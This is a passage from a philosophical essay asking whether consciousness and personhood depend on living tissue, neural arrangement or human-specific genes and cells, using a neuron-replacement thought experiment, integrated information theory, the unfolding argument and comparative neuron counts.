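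If he is right, chips that copied every spike but not the weaker electrical activity might leave something out. But the experiments concern attention, and a fly might attend to an object without feeling anything. The experiments also can't separate the rhythms from the signals that go with them. In the 2023 lecture, Godfrey-Smith says a conscious artificial system might not have to be alive or made of the same materials as an animal, but it would need hardware quite unlike today's computers. In *Studies on animal minds suggest consciousness is not computation*, he argues that artificial hardware is unlikely to reproduce these rhythms.

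### Block's adding machines

Ned Block's 2025 article *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* distinguishes a causal role, which is a pattern of causes and effects, from its realiser, the mechanism that carries out the pattern. Block illustrated the distinction with adding machines in a January 2026 interview with the physicist Sean Carroll.

An adding machine's role is to take in two numbers and give back their sum. One machine might do this with electronic circuits, another with relays and switches, and a third with gears. These machines play the same role through different mechanisms. A wooden abacus and an iron one differ in material but add by the same mechanism.

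Only the role matters in arithmetic, since 5 is the right answer however the machine reaches it. But a computer can carry out every calculation in a theory of freezing without any liquid turning solid. Block thinks reasoning is arguably like adding, so a machine that goes through the right steps really does reason. Consciousness may be more like freezing, in which case Henrietta's circuits could play the role of her neurons perfectly and still produce no experience.

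Block told Carroll that he cares about mechanisms, whereas he thinks Seth cares about the material. He thinks neurons that used other ions might work just as well. He tentatively suggests that the important mechanism is the brain's constant switching between electrical signals inside cells and chemical signals between them. He mentions comb jellies, early animals that seem to have had a largely electrical nervous system at one stage of life. They did not give rise to more complex animals, while the electrochemical line led to insects, octopuses and humans.

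Godfrey-Smith offers a simpler explanation for that history. A purely electrical nervous system might be very fast, but experience could not easily rewire it. Chemical synapses are easy to strengthen or weaken, so electrochemical brains may have succeeded because they are good at learning. If so, the history of comb jellies is weak evidence about consciousness, and a circuit that learned equally well by other means might lack nothing important.

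SelfAwarePatterns' *Does consciousness require biology?* argues that every mechanism also plays a causal role at a finer level, so the dispute may be about which level of detail matters. If a chemical process affects what a person says and does, another process with the same effects should be able to replace it. If it has no such effects, it is hard to see how anyone could discover that it mattered. Block accepts that explaining why biology is crucial would require a breakthrough.

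Seth describes a more specific mechanism proposed by the biochemist Nick Lane. Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that release energy from food, generate strong electromagnetic fields. Lane suggests that these fields influence how neurons fire, and that anaesthetics remove consciousness by disrupting the processes that produce them. Researchers can at least investigate this, but a drug that interferes with a neuron's energy supply will probably interfere with its signals too, so either effect might cause the loss of consciousness.

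One might also reject Block's distinction between roles and realisers. According to a keynote abstract for ESPP (2026), a conference on philosophy and psychology, the two are too closely bound up with each other in living, conscious beings to be separated in this way. Adding machines would then be a misleading model for brains. But this brings biological naturalism back towards Cao's view that circuits fall short because they couldn't do the neurons' work.

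Block gives each side a probability of 50 per cent, because nobody knows whether to judge unfamiliar beings by the computations or the mechanisms they share with us.

### What would rule circuits out

Although these views differ widely, *In Search of a Biological Crux for AI Consciousness* (Saad, 2024) proposes a claim that they all depend on. This claim, the biological requirement, says that having an experience requires having a biological state. It is meant to hold as a law of nature. If it is true, an entirely non-biological conscious machine may still be imaginable, or possible in a universe with other laws, but nobody could build one in ours.

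The claim that consciousness requires living tissue is weaker than the claim that biological states are sufficient for it. On what Saad calls hybrid views, an experience needs a living ingredient together with something else, such as the right organisation or a certain connection with the outside world. Consciousness might also depend on organisation alone but be "tethered" to biology, because the laws of nature allow only living brains to have that organisation. A hybrid view threatens premise 2, since circuits could do what neurons do and still lack the living ingredient. If consciousness is tethered, the threat is to premise 1, because no circuit could do what neurons do.

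Read literally, the requirement doesn't exclude Henrietta, because she has biological states such as her heartbeat and the working of her liver. To exclude her, a biological naturalist has to add that the biological states must be in the part of her that supports experience. If the surgeons replaced her body too, the requirement would exclude her without that addition.

Such a law would be hard to establish. Suppose neuroscientists found a neural state that occurred in people when, and only when, they were in pain. Saad points out that this wouldn't be enough, because the same people would also be in a certain functional state whenever they were in pain, and a machine might share that functional state. A machine might even be conscious because of some silicon state that no human has. Consciousness researchers mostly compare humans with other humans, all of whom have living brains, so they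 rarely test whether consciousness depends on being alive.

Pober and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, develop Schwitzgebel's argument that humans would be remarkably lucky to be among the few intelligent species made of the right material for consciousness. Copernicus taught astronomers not to assume that the Earth has a special place in the universe, and Pober and Schwitzgebel think we should be equally modest about consciousness. They assume that at least a thousand technological civilisations have existed or will exist across the observable universe, or one for every billion galaxies. They call this extremely conservative because the median estimate in one survey of scientists was more than one per galaxy.

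A reader of Schwitzgebel's announcement of the paper objected that Pober and Schwitzgebel assume what they should show. The reader's point was that nobody has found an intelligent alien made of other materials, and the estimates may already depend on such beings being possible. The objection is partly right, because Pober and Schwitzgebel do assume that sophisticated behaviour has arisen in different materials, and astronomers have found no alien civilisations. But the argument isn't circular, because they don't assume that the aliens are conscious. Another reader suggested that if intelligent life could easily arise in many materials, we might expect it to be more common than the estimates imply.

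Even if both assumptions are true, the argument weakens some biological views more than others. It makes it unlikely that consciousness requires human neurons, or perhaps even carbon. It gives much less reason to think that consciousness doesn't require life, because any alien that evolved would presumably be alive. Seth could accept that aliens with bodies full of hydraulic tubes are conscious and still deny that a computer feels anything. Pober and Schwitzgebel disagree with each other about whether their reasoning extends to computer chips.

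Consciousness may require living tissue, but nobody has yet given a strong reason to believe that it does. Seth's account of bodily regulation fits a being with an artificial brain and a living body, and his claim about cells depends on a disputed equivalence. Godfrey-Smith and Block identify features that circuits might lack, but they don't show that experience depends on them. Chalmers's argument gives only modest support to the opposite view.

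### Living tissue and personhood

If the requirement is true in the form that excludes Henrietta, her circuits leave her without experience. If persons must also be conscious, she is no longer a person. Living neural material would then be at least part of what made her a person, and line 3 of the argument against a special substance would be false. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar would disagree, because they deny that persons must be conscious.

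Line 4, the claim that humans have no special material that sets them apart as persons, would still be true if consciousness needed living tissue, because living neurons aren't unique to humans either. Dogs, crows and fruit flies also renew their tissue and regulate their bodies, and their neurons switch between electrical and chemical signals much as ours do. Living tissue could be necessary for personhood, but it isn't sufficient, since yeast is alive and hardly anyone thinks it is a person.

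The biological arguments make other animals seem more like us. Godfrey-Smith concludes that people have more reason for ethical caution about many distantly related animals than about present-day computers, whatever programs they run. According to SelfAwarePatterns, Block suggests that theories stressing biological mechanisms will tend to favour simple animals over artificial systems. Someone who denies that a machine could be a person because it lacks living tissue must therefore find another way to explain why a human is a person and a fly is not.

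## If the material is not special, can the arrangement be?

Dogs and fruit flies have living neurons just as humans do, but a fly's neurons form a very different network from a human's. This suggests the usual response to the argument against a special substance, which is that a whole can matter even if all its parts are replaceable. A printer can set a poem in new type without losing any of it, but the same letters in alphabetical order would be worth nothing. Perhaps none of Henrietta's neurons was precious, and the pattern they formed made her a person.

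Someone who gives this response can accept both premises of the argument and its conclusion. If the pattern made Henrietta a person and the surgeons preserved it, she should still be a person when she wakes. They reject only the further inference from "no special material" to "nothing special in the brain". How well the response works depends on what "arrangement" means, and philosophers and neuroscientists have meant at least four things by it.

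### Four meanings of "arrangement"

The arrangement Chalmers has in mind is functional organisation, the pattern of dependence among the states of a system's parts, whatever the parts are. If Henrietta's circuits match her neurons closely enough, her new brain has this arrangement by definition. The system of marks on paper kept by Chalmers's imaginary clerk also has it by definition.

Others focus on a much coarser architecture. According to *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Thought* (2025), the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed the global workspace theory in 1988, and neuroscientists such as Stanislas Dehaene later refined it. On this theory, the brain runs many specialised processes at once, mostly unconsciously, and information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that broadcasts it to all of them. For instance, when a driver deep in conversation notices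 a siren, the sound can then affect her steering, her memory and what she says next.

This helps a patient whose circuits match her neurons only roughly. Chalmers's principle does not guarantee that she is conscious, but she could easily still have a workspace. But many other things could have one too. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Consciousness and AI*, it seems possible to build such features into conventional computers. Schwitzgebel calls workspace theory probably the leading scientific theory of consciousness, and notes that Dehaene and two collaborators argued in 2017 that a few straightforward changes could make self-driving cars conscious. Even if they are right, few people would conclude that scrapping such a car is as wrong as killing its driver. So a workspace might be enough for consciousness but not for personhood.

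Aristotle held that a thing's form makes its matter the kind of thing it is, and that the form of a living thing is its soul. By "soul" he meant roughly an organised capacity to live as its kind does. Plants feed and grow, animals also perceive, and humans also reason. In *On the Soul* he remarks that if an eye were an animal, sight would be its soul, and that a stone eye is an eye in name only.

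Aristotle also thought that a form needs suitable matter, since nobody could make a saw out of wool. That puts him closer to Cao, with her contact lens, than to Chalmers. His view of Henrietta is hard to guess. The stone eye isn't a real eye because it can't see, but her circuits let her see, walk and reason, so perhaps they count as organs of her living body. However, they don't feed or grow, and if the surgeons replaced her body as well, there would be no living thing left for the form to belong to.

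The remaining meaning of "arrangement" is physical causal structure, which is the pattern of which parts of a system actually act on which. The most developed theory based on causal structure leads to very different conclusions about some machines than functional organisation does, although the two ideas sound similar.

### Same behaviour, different causes

Integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004, starts from features that every experience supposedly has. In *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* (2025), Marshall, Findlay and colleagues list five: an experience exists for its subject, is specific, forms a single whole, has definite limits and has a structure. They infer that any physical system that produces an experience must have matching features in how its parts affect one another.

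The most important feature here is being a single whole. It is measured by a number, φ (phi), which represents how much cutting the system in two at its weakest point would change the system's influence on itself. Two clocks on a shelf have a φ of zero because separating them doesn't change how either one runs. If groups of parts overlap, only the group with the highest φ counts as a conscious system. IIT's defenders call this rule exclusion and such a group a complex. A second number, capital Φ, adds up all the causal structure inside a complex and is supposed to measure how much consciousness it has.

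Some facts about the brain fit this picture. The cerebellum has more neurons than the cortex but doesn't seem essential for experience, and its circuits work largely as separate modules. Researchers have also sent magnetic pulses into people's brains and recorded the electrical response. An index of the response's complexity and spread reliably distinguishes conscious from unconscious states in sleep, under anaesthesia and after brain injury. But the index isn't φ, which is far too hard to compute for a brain. Marshall and colleagues acknowledge that proponents of several newer theories also claim to explain these results, though they stress that IIT predicted them.

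*Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) applies the theory to two tiny systems. One, the target, has four units, each on or off, which affect one another according to fixed rules. The other is a simple computer with 117 units. Four of these hold a copy of the target's current state, others store its rules as a program, and a selector uses both to find the next state. A clock then triggers the registers to update. The computer needs eight updates for each of the target's steps, but otherwise goes through the same sequence of states forever.

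The target formed a single complex with a high Φ for its size. The computer as a whole had a φ of zero and broke up into 24 small complexes, each with a Φ of at most 6. A second target had a very different causal structure from the first, but the causal structure of the computer simulating it was much the same as before. Treating groups of the computer's units as single larger units didn't make its causal structure match the target's. Findlay and colleagues conclude that, if IIT is true, a computer could reproduce all of a person's behaviour, possibly even by simulating her neurons, without having her experience.

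Chalmers has reason to object, because the four copied states seem to depend on one another just as the target's do if one looks at the computer only at every eighth update. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) report in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* that he has asked why an IIT analysis, which covers every level of description, doesn't reveal the target's structure at that level. They answer that in a conventional computer one simulated unit can affect another only through shared components, such as the processor, and that these bottlenecks keep integration low at every level.

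In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, Kanai and Ma (2026) object that this approach starts from individual pieces of hardware, although a combination of several pieces might better reflect how the system organises itself. They also doubt exclusion, the claim that a system can be conscious at only one level. If exclusion is false, a simulation might have experiences at its own coarse level whatever its transistors are doing.

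IIT does not rule out consciousness in silicon. Albantakis and Tononi (2021), in *What we are is more than what we do*, say that an artificial brain with a causal structure very like a natural one's would be conscious in the same sense as humans are. Henrietta's circuits might meet this condition, since each replaces a neuron and acts on the same neighbours, but much would depend on what is inside them. Marshall and colleagues require any large unit made of smaller ones to be integrated itself, so a chip that looks things up in a stored program might not count as a unit.

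Suppose the surgeons then moved all the chips' programs to one computer, which sent the same signals to her body by radio. If IIT is right, her experience would disintegrate, although she would go on talking as before. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) uses variations on the replacement case to challenge IIT's defenders about such consequences. If the surgeons moved the programs one at a time, they could produce another patient like Joe. Exclusion might allow a sudden change instead, because a small alteration could give a different group of parts the highest φ. That would at least explain why experience changed suddenly at that point, which a bare threshold doesn't.

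### The unfolding argument

A more general objection to IIT is that it implies only systems with feedback loops are conscious, even though a system without loops can produce any behaviour that a system with them can. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness*, the theory has this implication because the parts of a conscious system must act on one another.

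Kanai and Ma describe a system simple enough to build from two lamps and a button. Every second, lamp A does what lamp B was doing a second earlier. Lamp B comes on if, a second earlier, either A was on or someone was pressing the button, but not both. Both lamps start off. If someone presses the button once, A soon begins to flash every other second and keeps flashing. Pressing it again while A is on stops the flashing. Each lamp affects the other, so the system contains a loop.

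A long row of lamp pairs can replace the two lamps, with one pair for each second. Each pair takes its state from the pair before it and is used only once. Anyone who reads the A lamps in order will see the same flashes, and the button will have the same effects, for as long as the row lasts. Nothing in the row affects anything earlier in it, so the row's φ is zero.

Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfolding Argument*, cite theorems showing that for any network with loops, there is a loop-free one that gives the same responses to any desired accuracy, though it often needs many more units. A person's brain would therefore have a loop-free twin that pressed the same buttons in every experiment and described the same colours. The paper argues that scientists must ultimately test theories of consciousness against such reports. Brain scans can't replace the reports, because how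 brain activity relates to consciousness is itself in dispute. Integrated information theory (IIT) implies that the twin feels nothing. Either the twin's reports refute IIT, or its defenders must dismiss the reports on that basis, in which case no experiment could prove the theory wrong.

Defenders of IIT accept that such twins are possible. Albantakis and Tononi cite a similar theorem and conclude that what a system does is a poor guide to whether it feels anything. They point out that a camera can be made to fixate on a dot, but that is no reason to think it experiences the space around the dot, as a person does. Their colleagues want to test the theory on healthy adults, who are certainly conscious, before extending it to harder cases. One can also reject the restriction on brain scans. Once a measure has matched people's reports in many experiments, it seems reasonable to rely on it for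 patients who cannot report.

Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022), in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, reply that this undermines the theory's foundations. If experience can vary while every report stays the same, it has no influence on reports, and nobody can trust what people say about their experience. But the five features IIT starts from come from such reports. This seems a serious problem for anyone confident in IIT, but it doesn't show that the loop-free twin is conscious.

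*A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (Hoel, 2026) extends the problem from IIT to theories based on functional organisation. For any behaviour that a program can produce, there is a shortest program that produces it. If a theory implies different conclusions about consciousness for this program and the one the brain actually runs, it has the same problem as IIT. If the conclusions are always the same, the theory is really about behaviour, and nobody could test it, because its predictions would never differ from what scientists already infer from behaviour. The argument therefore threatens the position of anyone who thinks the inner workings of a brain matter, including Chalmers. Hoel also cites a recent result that a fixed loop-free network can't substitute for a looped one that keeps learning. Since people never stop learning, a real person's twin may be harder to build than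 Doerig and colleagues suggest.

The lamps and the row do differ physically. As Kanai and Ma point out, someone can hold lamp B on with one hand and change everything that happens afterwards. To get the same effect in the row, she would have to keep every B lamp on from that point. An engineer can detect this difference, but nobody has yet found a way to tell whether it matters to experience.

### A nation that acts like a brain

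In 1978, Block objected to the view that the right functional organisation is enough for a mind by imagining the people of China acting out a brain. A billion of them would have two-way radios that connected them with one another and with an artificial body. Each would follow simple rules about when to signal and to whom, so that together they controlled the body as a brain would. If that view is right, the nation would have a mind for as long as the exercise lasted, and might have a headache even if no citizen had one.

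A brain has about a hundred billion neurons, so to match it cell by cell, each person in Block's nation would have to do the work of about a hundred neurons, many of which fire several times a second. People with radios could not keep up. Campero and colleagues suggest that Block's case might therefore show only that consciousness needs the right timing. Kanai and Ma similarly argue that many bizarre systems lack the density of events or the inner structure of a real brain. They add that if a nation did have everything that matters for a mind, its strangeness would not be an argument against its having one.

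IIT gives a more principled reason to deny that the nation is conscious. Each citizen has a highly integrated brain, and IIT's exclusion postulate doesn't allow complexes to overlap. If the citizens' brains have a higher φ than the nation, as seems likely, there are a billion minds in China and no additional mind belonging to the nation. But this has the odd result that replacing the citizens with simple automatic radios might bring a mind into existence.

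Block had already considered a rule of this kind, which Putnam had proposed to keep swarms of minds from counting as one mind. Block imagined tiny creatures who build spaceships that behave exactly like atoms. If a human traveller lived among them and ate the local food for years, her body would come to be made of these ships. It is very hard to believe that she would gradually stop feeling anything just because the ships had creatures inside them. Anyone who trusts that judgement should be cautious about denying that the nation has a mind merely because its parts have minds.

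The nation is therefore a real difficulty for anyone who thinks arrangement alone makes a mind, though perhaps an acceptable one. It also suggests that the same arrangement could exist in something very unlike a brain. If Henrietta is a person purely because of her functional organisation, and a nation could have that organisation, then the nation would briefly be a person too, and telling everyone to put down their radios would be morally serious.

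### Does a rock have the arrangement too?

If almost everything had the arrangement of a brain, that arrangement could hardly be what makes someone a person. Putnam argued that, with a free enough choice of labels, almost any physical object goes through the steps of any computation. A rock warming in the sun, for example, is in a slightly different state every second. If we labeled its states "A on" for the seconds when lamp A would have been on and "A off" for the rest, the rock would have gone through the same sequence as the lamp. A long enough list of labels could match the rock's states to those of Henrietta's brain for an afternoon.

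The standard reply is that the labels match only what actually happened. The lamps would have stopped flashing if someone had pressed the button again, but nothing about the rock corresponds to this. Chalmers's definition already accounts for this difference, because the dependency relations specify what each part would do in every possible state of the others. A recording of Henrietta's brain activity would fail to meet the definition for the same reason.

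Putnam's defenders answer that someone who may define states however she likes can match the rock even to what would have happened under different conditions. She could count "warm on Tuesday or cracked on Friday" as a single state. Kanai and Ma rule this out by requiring each state to be a real difference in the system that affects how it responds when disturbed, though they admit they have no general method for finding such states. Still, it is reasonable to think that a neuron's firing is a genuine event in the brain and that being warm on Tuesday or cracked on Friday is not a genuine state of a rock.

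What an ordinary circuit computes can also depend on how we label its voltages. Campero and colleagues describe a device that outputs a high voltage only when both its inputs are high. If high voltage means "true", the device computes "and". If high voltage means "false", the same device computes "or". This is awkward for the view that experience depends on what a circuit's voltages represent to an observer, but not for the view that it depends on the causal pattern, because the pattern of voltages is the same under either label.

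One might still wonder why Henrietta's toothache should depend on what her circuits would have done in other circumstances. Campero and colleagues mention the argument that anaesthetics presumably work by blocking activity that would otherwise have occurred, not by disabling neurons that would have stayed silent anyway. Defenders of IIT predict instead that silent neurons contribute to experience as long as they could fire, and that disabling them would change the experience. Experiments on people might help to settle at least this disagreement.

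### Which level of detail?

Even if consciousness depends on arrangement, it is unclear whether any arrangement is found in all humans and only in humans. The answer depends on how much detail the description of the arrangement includes, because Chalmers allows that the same brain has a different organisation at each level of description.

| Level of detail | Humans who lack the arrangement | Others who have it or could have it |
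|---|---|---|
| Two halves that affect each other | People who have lost a hemisphere to surgery | Many animals and very simple devices |
| A global workspace | People in a deep coma, and perhaps newborns | Probably other mammals, and possibly conventional computers |
| A highly integrated causal structure | People in dreamless sleep or under anaesthesia, for as long as it lasts | Probably other mammals, and possibly brain-like hardware |
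| The regions and main pathways of a typical adult brain | Newborns, and people with unusual development or large injuries | Great apes in most respects, and any circuit copy |
| Every neuron and connection in Henrietta's brain | Everyone except Henrietta | Her functional duplicate |

The two columns on the right trade off against each other. Adding detail to a description can exclude beings that used to fit it, but can never include new ones. A description that covers apes at first and only Henrietta by the end will exclude both apes and other humans along the way. For some level of detail to cover all humans and no apes, every ape would have to be excluded before any human was.

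The brain's arrangement is unlikely to be special either, because human brains vary so much. Some children are born with almost no cortex, and doctors have described a few who smile, cry and respond to familiar people. A chimpanzee's brain is organised much more like a typical adult human's than these children's brains are. Any description loose enough to include these children will probably include chimpanzees too, unless it mentions something other than organisation, such as having human parents.

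One could avoid this by listing the arrangement of every living human's brain and defining a person as anything whose brain is on the list, which would include all humans and nothing else that now exists. But the arrangements would have nothing in common except that they belong to humans, so the actual criterion would be species membership. Aristotle's form has a similar problem. Every living human has the form of a living human, and no chimpanzee does, but this is true by definition. One would still have to explain why having that form gives anyone a right not to be killed.

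Theories of consciousness don't supply the missing level. IIT's exclusion rule selects the level with the highest φ, but it applies to dogs as much as to people. Kanai and Ma leave the choice open. *Is artificial consciousness achievable?* (2024) notes that some fine details may not be needed to reproduce a brain's higher-level properties, but also cites Cao's point that complex, integrated functions constrain the details more than simple ones. These are claims about what consciousness requires, and there is no reason to expect those requirements to coincide with the boundary of a species.

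An arrangement could still be part of why humans matter even if it isn't unique to them, as with the capacity to feel pain. The response from organisation therefore shows that the brain can be important even though its parts are replaceable, but not that this importance is unique to humans.

Some things owe their value to their history. A perfect copy of a Vermeer isn't a Vermeer, because Vermeer didn't paint it. Someone could argue similarly about Henrietta, that only a being with human origins can be a person. But then her arrangement is at most part of what makes her a person, and the requirement of human origins needs its own defence.

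If the arrangement is enough by itself to ground personhood, then anyone who copies it makes another person. Kanai and Ma point out that two systems with the same organisation are two instances of it, just as two people with very similar brains are two people. If surgeons built a duplicate of Henrietta and left the original alone, there would be two persons in the hospital, and nobody could justify killing either one on the ground that the other was just the same.

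## Is there anything in the human brain that no other animal has?

Dogs and flies also have living neurons, and a description of the brain's organisation loose enough to fit every human would probably fit chimpanzees too. Biologists have proposed more specific features that other brains might lack, such as an exceptional number of neurons, a gene or a type of cell. To set humans apart as persons, such a feature would have to occur in all humans and in nothing else.

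### Counting neurons

An African elephant's brain weighs about three times as much as a human's, but humans have the highest encephalization quotient, which compares an animal's brain size with the size expected for a mammal of its body size. Humans score 7 or 8, whales and dolphins about 3, and the African elephant 1.3. But capuchin monkeys score higher than great apes, which behave more flexibly. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, therefore suggest counting neurons instead.

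To count brain cells, they grind a piece of preserved tissue in detergent until only the cell nuclei are left floating in the liquid, then add a dye that makes the nuclei glow. After shaking the liquid, they count the nuclei in a few tiny samples and scale up to the full volume. If 100 nanolitres contain 200 nuclei and there are 50 millilitres of liquid, the tissue had about 100 million cells. An antibody that marks only the nuclei of neurons shows how many of those cells were neurons.

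Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, applied the same method to a whale.

| Species | Brain mass | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cerebral cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| African elephant | 4.6 kg | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |
| Northern minke whale | 2.7 kg | 57 billion | 3.2 billion |
| Human (average) | about 1.5 kg | 86 billion | 16 billion |

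The elephant has three times as many neurons as a human, but 97.5 per cent of them are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps coordinate movement. Its cortex, the outer part of the brain on which planning and reasoning largely depend, is twice as heavy as a human's but has only a third as many neurons.

Primates fit more neurons into a brain of a given size than other mammals do. In other mammals, the neurons of the cortex become larger and more spread out as their number grows. This happens much less in primates. According to Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, brain mass rises with the number of neurons *N* roughly as *N*^1.29 in other mammals and as *N*^1.13 in primates. So if one primate species has ten times as many neurons as another, we would expect its brain to be about 13 times as heavy, compared with about 19 times for the same difference between two other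 mammals.

The human brain has about the mass this rule predicts for a primate with 86 billion neurons. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* concludes that it "is not extraordinary within primates", except that it has more neurons than any other primate brain. The human cortex has about twice as many neurons as a gorilla's or an orangutan's. It holds 19 per cent of the brain's neurons, which is within the range of 12 to 25 per cent that *The uniqueness of the human brain* gives for most mammals.

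Even the human lead in cortical neurons is open to some doubt. *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex* reports an average of 37.2 billion in ten long-finned pilot whales, almost twice the human figure it uses for comparison. Its estimate comes from stereology, in which researchers count cells in small areas of thin slices and extrapolate. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues suspect that such studies of whales have sampled too little. An earlier one estimated that the minke whale has 12.8 billion cortical neurons after counting at most 215 neurons per brain, in 12 or 13 slices out of more than 3,000. In the whale that Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues studied, neuron density varied almost fourfold across the cortex, so a few small samples could easily mislead.

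This criticism is persuasive, but their figure comes from doubling the result for half of one whale's brain. They also predict that a pilot whale has only about 3 billion cortical neurons, but they haven't counted a pilot whale's neurons. Humans probably do have the most cortical neurons of any animal.

### People with far fewer neurons

The number of neurons in the human cortex varies widely from person to person. *The uniqueness of the human brain* compares three studies, which found ranges of 7.2 to 14.4 billion, 10 to 25 billion, and 14.7 to 32 billion. Differences in method may explain some of the disagreement between the studies, but within each study some people had at least twice as many neurons as others. The person with 7.2 billion had slightly fewer than an average gorilla, which has about 8 billion.

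Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect half of a child's cortex to stop severe epileptic seizures. If the child started with 16 billion cortical neurons, about 8 billion remain, about as many as a gorilla has. Many of these children walk, talk and go to school, though usually with some weakness on one side of the body.

The cerebellum contains about 69 billion of the 86 billion neurons in a typical human brain, and a few people are born without one. In 2014, doctors in China described a 24-year-old woman whose brain scan showed no cerebellum. She had learned to walk and speak late and was still unsteady on her feet, but she was married and had a daughter. If the rest of her brain was typical, she had about a fifth of the usual number of neurons.

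In infants with anencephaly, the top of the skull and most of the brain above the brainstem never form, and most of these infants die within hours or days of birth. They are human beings, so no feature of a working cortex belongs to all humans. Anyone who replies that these infants aren't persons has to give up the claim that all humans are persons.

### Genes that enlarge the cortex

A gene can pass the first test, which a feature of the cortex fails, because an infant with anencephaly still has a human genome. One candidate, *ARHGAP11B*, arose about five million years ago as a partial copy of an older gene, after the human line had separated from the chimpanzee line. A later change to a single letter of its DNA gave its protein a sequence of 47 amino acids that the older gene's protein lacks. That sequence allows the gene to multiply the stem cells from which the brain grows.

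MPI-CBG's *Evolutionary key for a bigger brain* reports that in 2020 Michael Heide, Wieland Huttner and colleagues gave the gene to marmosets, small monkeys whose brains are normally almost smooth. The team examined the fetuses 50 days before they were due. The neocortex, which makes up most of the cortex, was larger than normal and had begun to fold. It also had more stem cells, and more neurons in its upper layers. Huttner said the team confined the study to fetuses because it could not foresee how the gene might affect the brain after birth.

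Mice with *ARHGAP11B* have lived to adulthood. According to *Human-specific ARHGAP11B ensures human-like basal progenitor levels in hominid cerebral organoids*, they kept their larger neocortex and had better cognitive abilities than ordinary mice. Researchers have also put *SRGAP2C*, a duplicated gene that is now standard in humans, into transgenic monkeys. So these genes are unique to humans only in the sense that no other living species acquired them through evolution. If *ARHGAP11B* were enough to make its owner a person, the mice would be persons. Neanderthals and Denisovans, two extinct groups of close relatives, also had the gene, so it wasn't unique to *Homo sapiens* in the past either.

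The *NOTCH2NL* genes are a stronger candidate. Their protein keeps the brain's stem cells dividing for longer before they turn into neurons. *Genetic diversity and regulatory features of human-specific NOTCH2NL duplications* (Real, Hebbar et al., 2026) compares the relevant part of chromosome 1 in 70 human and 12 ape sequences. Apes have similar genes, but without the deletion of four DNA letters that seems to be essential for making the protein. Humans have three working versions, called A, B and C.

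Every human sequence had version A. Of the 69 that Real and colleagues newly examined, only 46 had version B, and four had lost version C. People inherit one copy of chromosome 1 from each parent, so if a third of all copies lack version B, about one person in nine should have no version B (1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9). This may make little difference to them, since the three versions are nearly identical and an extra version A has usually replaced the missing B. Still, *A dyad of human-specific NBPF14 and NOTCH2NLB orchestrates cortical progenitor abundance* describes version B and a partner gene as crucial to the expansion of the human neocortex, even though many people apparently lack version B.

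Version A is therefore the best genetic candidate. But 70 sequences are a small sample of billions of people, and deletions in the same part of chromosome 1 cause known disorders. Neanderthals and Denisovans also had *NOTCH2NL* genes, though *Evolution of Human Brain Size-Associated NOTCH2NL Genes Proceeds toward Reduced Protein Levels* (Lodewijk, Fernandes and colleagues, 2020) reports evidence that their variants differed from ours.

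A third gene, *TKTL1*, attracted attention because it seemed to separate modern humans even from Neanderthals. The modern version of its protein differs by a single amino acid from the older version found in Neanderthals. *Human TKTL1 implies greater neurogenesis in frontal neocortex of modern humans* (2022) reported laboratory experiments in which the modern version increased the number of a kind of stem cell that produces many neurons. Critics pointed out that some people alive today have the older version. Pinson, Maricic and Zeberg (2023), in *Response to Comment on "Human TKTL1 implies greater neurogenesis in frontal neocortex"*, replied that this was already known, and that whether the change had any further consequences was a separate question.

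In *Evaluating the effects of archaic protein-altering variants in living human adults*, Molz, Lana Alberro and colleagues (2025) searched for those people in the genetic data of about 455,000 volunteers in the UK Biobank, a large medical database, and found 62 carriers of the older version. In the five unrelated carriers who had brain scans, the size and thickness of the frontal lobes mostly fell within the middle half of the range for comparable people. These scans make a dramatic effect unlikely, but five are too few to rule out a small one. Of nine men who had only the older version, four had a college or university degree.

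Molz and colleagues also checked 37 other places in the genome where all modern humans were thought to differ from their archaic relatives. At 17, they found living people with the archaic variant. A disproportionate number of these people had African or East Asian ancestry, because geneticists had drawn up the original list largely from European data. *Homo sapiens-specific evolution unveiled by ancient southern African genomes* similarly notes that some variants involved in neuron growth, once thought universal in humans, vary widely in some populations. If one of these variants were the test of personhood, some living people would fail it because of their ancestry.

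### Cells that seemed to be only human

In 1925, the anatomist Constantin von Economo described unusually long, thin neurons in two regions of the human cortex, though Santiago Ramón y Cajal had already drawn such cells in 1899 (Banovac, Sedmak and colleagues, 2021, *Von Economo Neurons*). For a time, biologists knew of them only in humans and apes. Because they were densest in humans, some suggested that they contributed to social awareness and intuition. Researchers then found them in whales and elephants, which still fitted the idea that they were special to large-brained, social animals. But *Bias and Misrepresentation of Science Undermines Productive Discourse on Animal Welfare Policy* lists later discoveries in macaques, pygmy hippopotamuses, cows, pigs, deer, sheep, horses, manatees, walruses and zebras.

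The rosehip neuron is a more recent candidate. Researchers in Hungary and the United States announced it in 2018, after finding it by different methods. According to the Allen Institute's *Scientists identify a new kind of human brain cell*, it switches on a set of genes that the American team had not seen in any type of mouse brain cell. Live Science's *Scientists Find a Strange New Cell in Human Brains* reports that rosehip neurons inhibit other neurons and make up about 10 per cent of the first layer of the neocortex, the only layer the researchers examined.

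Mice are a poor test of whether a cell is unique to humans, since a cell they lack could still be common in chimpanzees. Trygve Bakken, who helped discover rosehip neurons, told Popular Science that monkeys and dolphins might have them too (*A new type of neuron lurks in the human brain*).

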